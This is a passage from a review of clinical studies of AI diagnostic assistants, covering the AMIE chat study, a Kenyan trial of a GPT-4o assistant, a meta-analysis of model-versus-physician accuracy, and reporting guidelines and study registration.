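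One hundred patients completed a chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw a doctor. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients and needed a computer, because the video link did not work on phones. No chat was stopped for safety reasons, but the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and emergencies, so this result applies only to a fairly low-risk group under constant supervision.

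Eight weeks later, three internists worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). This match was in the top three for 75% of patients and came first for 56%. The team compared only AMIE's lists with the final diagnosis, so there are no equivalent figures for the doctors.

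For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference was a doctor's judgement. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before the visit, so their judgement was not fully independent of AMIE. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients than for the other 46. It would have been better for the doctors to write down their own diagnoses before opening the transcript.

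Three physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine patients and read their records, while AMIE had only the chat. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two were equally good.

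To blind the raters, Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, had a model put all the plans into one format, and checked 270 of the results by hand. They report that raters guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases, but raters made a guess in 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right. The blinding was incomplete, though it worked better than in most earlier studies.

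Unlike the evidence above, the Kenyan trial directly measured whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the trial saw 9,691 enrolled patients.

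The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were lower with the assistant, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The team designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

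Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations did see a difference. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. A study that measured only the quality of the notes would have reported a clear success. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of AI decision support, and only five reported any outcome for patients.

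Clinicians in the same network also often failed to follow sound advice from the assistant and sometimes accepted harmful advice. Agweyu's expert panel rated 918 of 1,000 serious warnings from the assistant as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed only 195, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. An earlier review of 1,469 records, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes.

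### The wider evidence and the reporting guidelines

Weak comparisons are common. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024 and judged 63 of them (76%) to be at high risk of bias. The main reasons were small test sets and unknown training data, the second of which made it impossible to show that the cases were new to the model. The COPD study also used a small test set and a model with unknown training data.

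The models in the 83 studies averaged 52.1% accuracy, a figure that is now out of date. Only 17 studies compared models with physicians. Physicians as a whole were 9.9 percentage points more accurate (interval −2.3 to 22.0), and expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate (4.4 to 27.1). The paper reports "no significant performance difference" from physicians overall, but the interval is compatible with anything from a slight lead for the models to a large one for the doctors. Models and non-expert physicians were almost equally accurate, which again shows how much the result depends on the doctors chosen. Leaving out the studies at high risk of bias changed the results little, but a test suggested that some unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished.

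Reporting guidelines are meant to make such faults visible. TRIPOD-LLM covers research that uses large language models, STARD-AI covers studies of AI's diagnostic accuracy, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Together, their overlapping requirements cover the exact model and version, the prompts and settings, the source of the cases and reference answers, and how people scored the outputs. They also cover how the team chose the number of cases, which analyses it planned in advance, and who funded the work.

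The Polish team drew on TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI, but following a guideline does not make a study sound. The team disclosed that the raters saw the sources, that no second ratings survive and that the main analysis changed. These disclosures let readers judge the 25-point gap, but they do not replace the missing ratings.

Registering a study, unlike completing a checklist, leaves a dated public record of the plan. Brodeur's team registered the Boston study with safety and patients' experience as its main outcomes, so the comparison with doctors was secondary from the start. Bean's team also registered its design, so it could state exactly what had changed when software failures forced it to replace 98 participants and change its rule for ending recruitment. Cusacovich and colleagues did not register their study because it involved no real patients, but they published the protocol, cases and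 data.

A vignette study can register its plan as easily as Bean's study did. Besides the main outcome, the plan should cover how many times each model will run, how failed outputs will be counted, what the doctors may consult and what the raters will know. In the Polish study, one sentence committing the team to average all eligible runs would have removed the need to choose which run to report.
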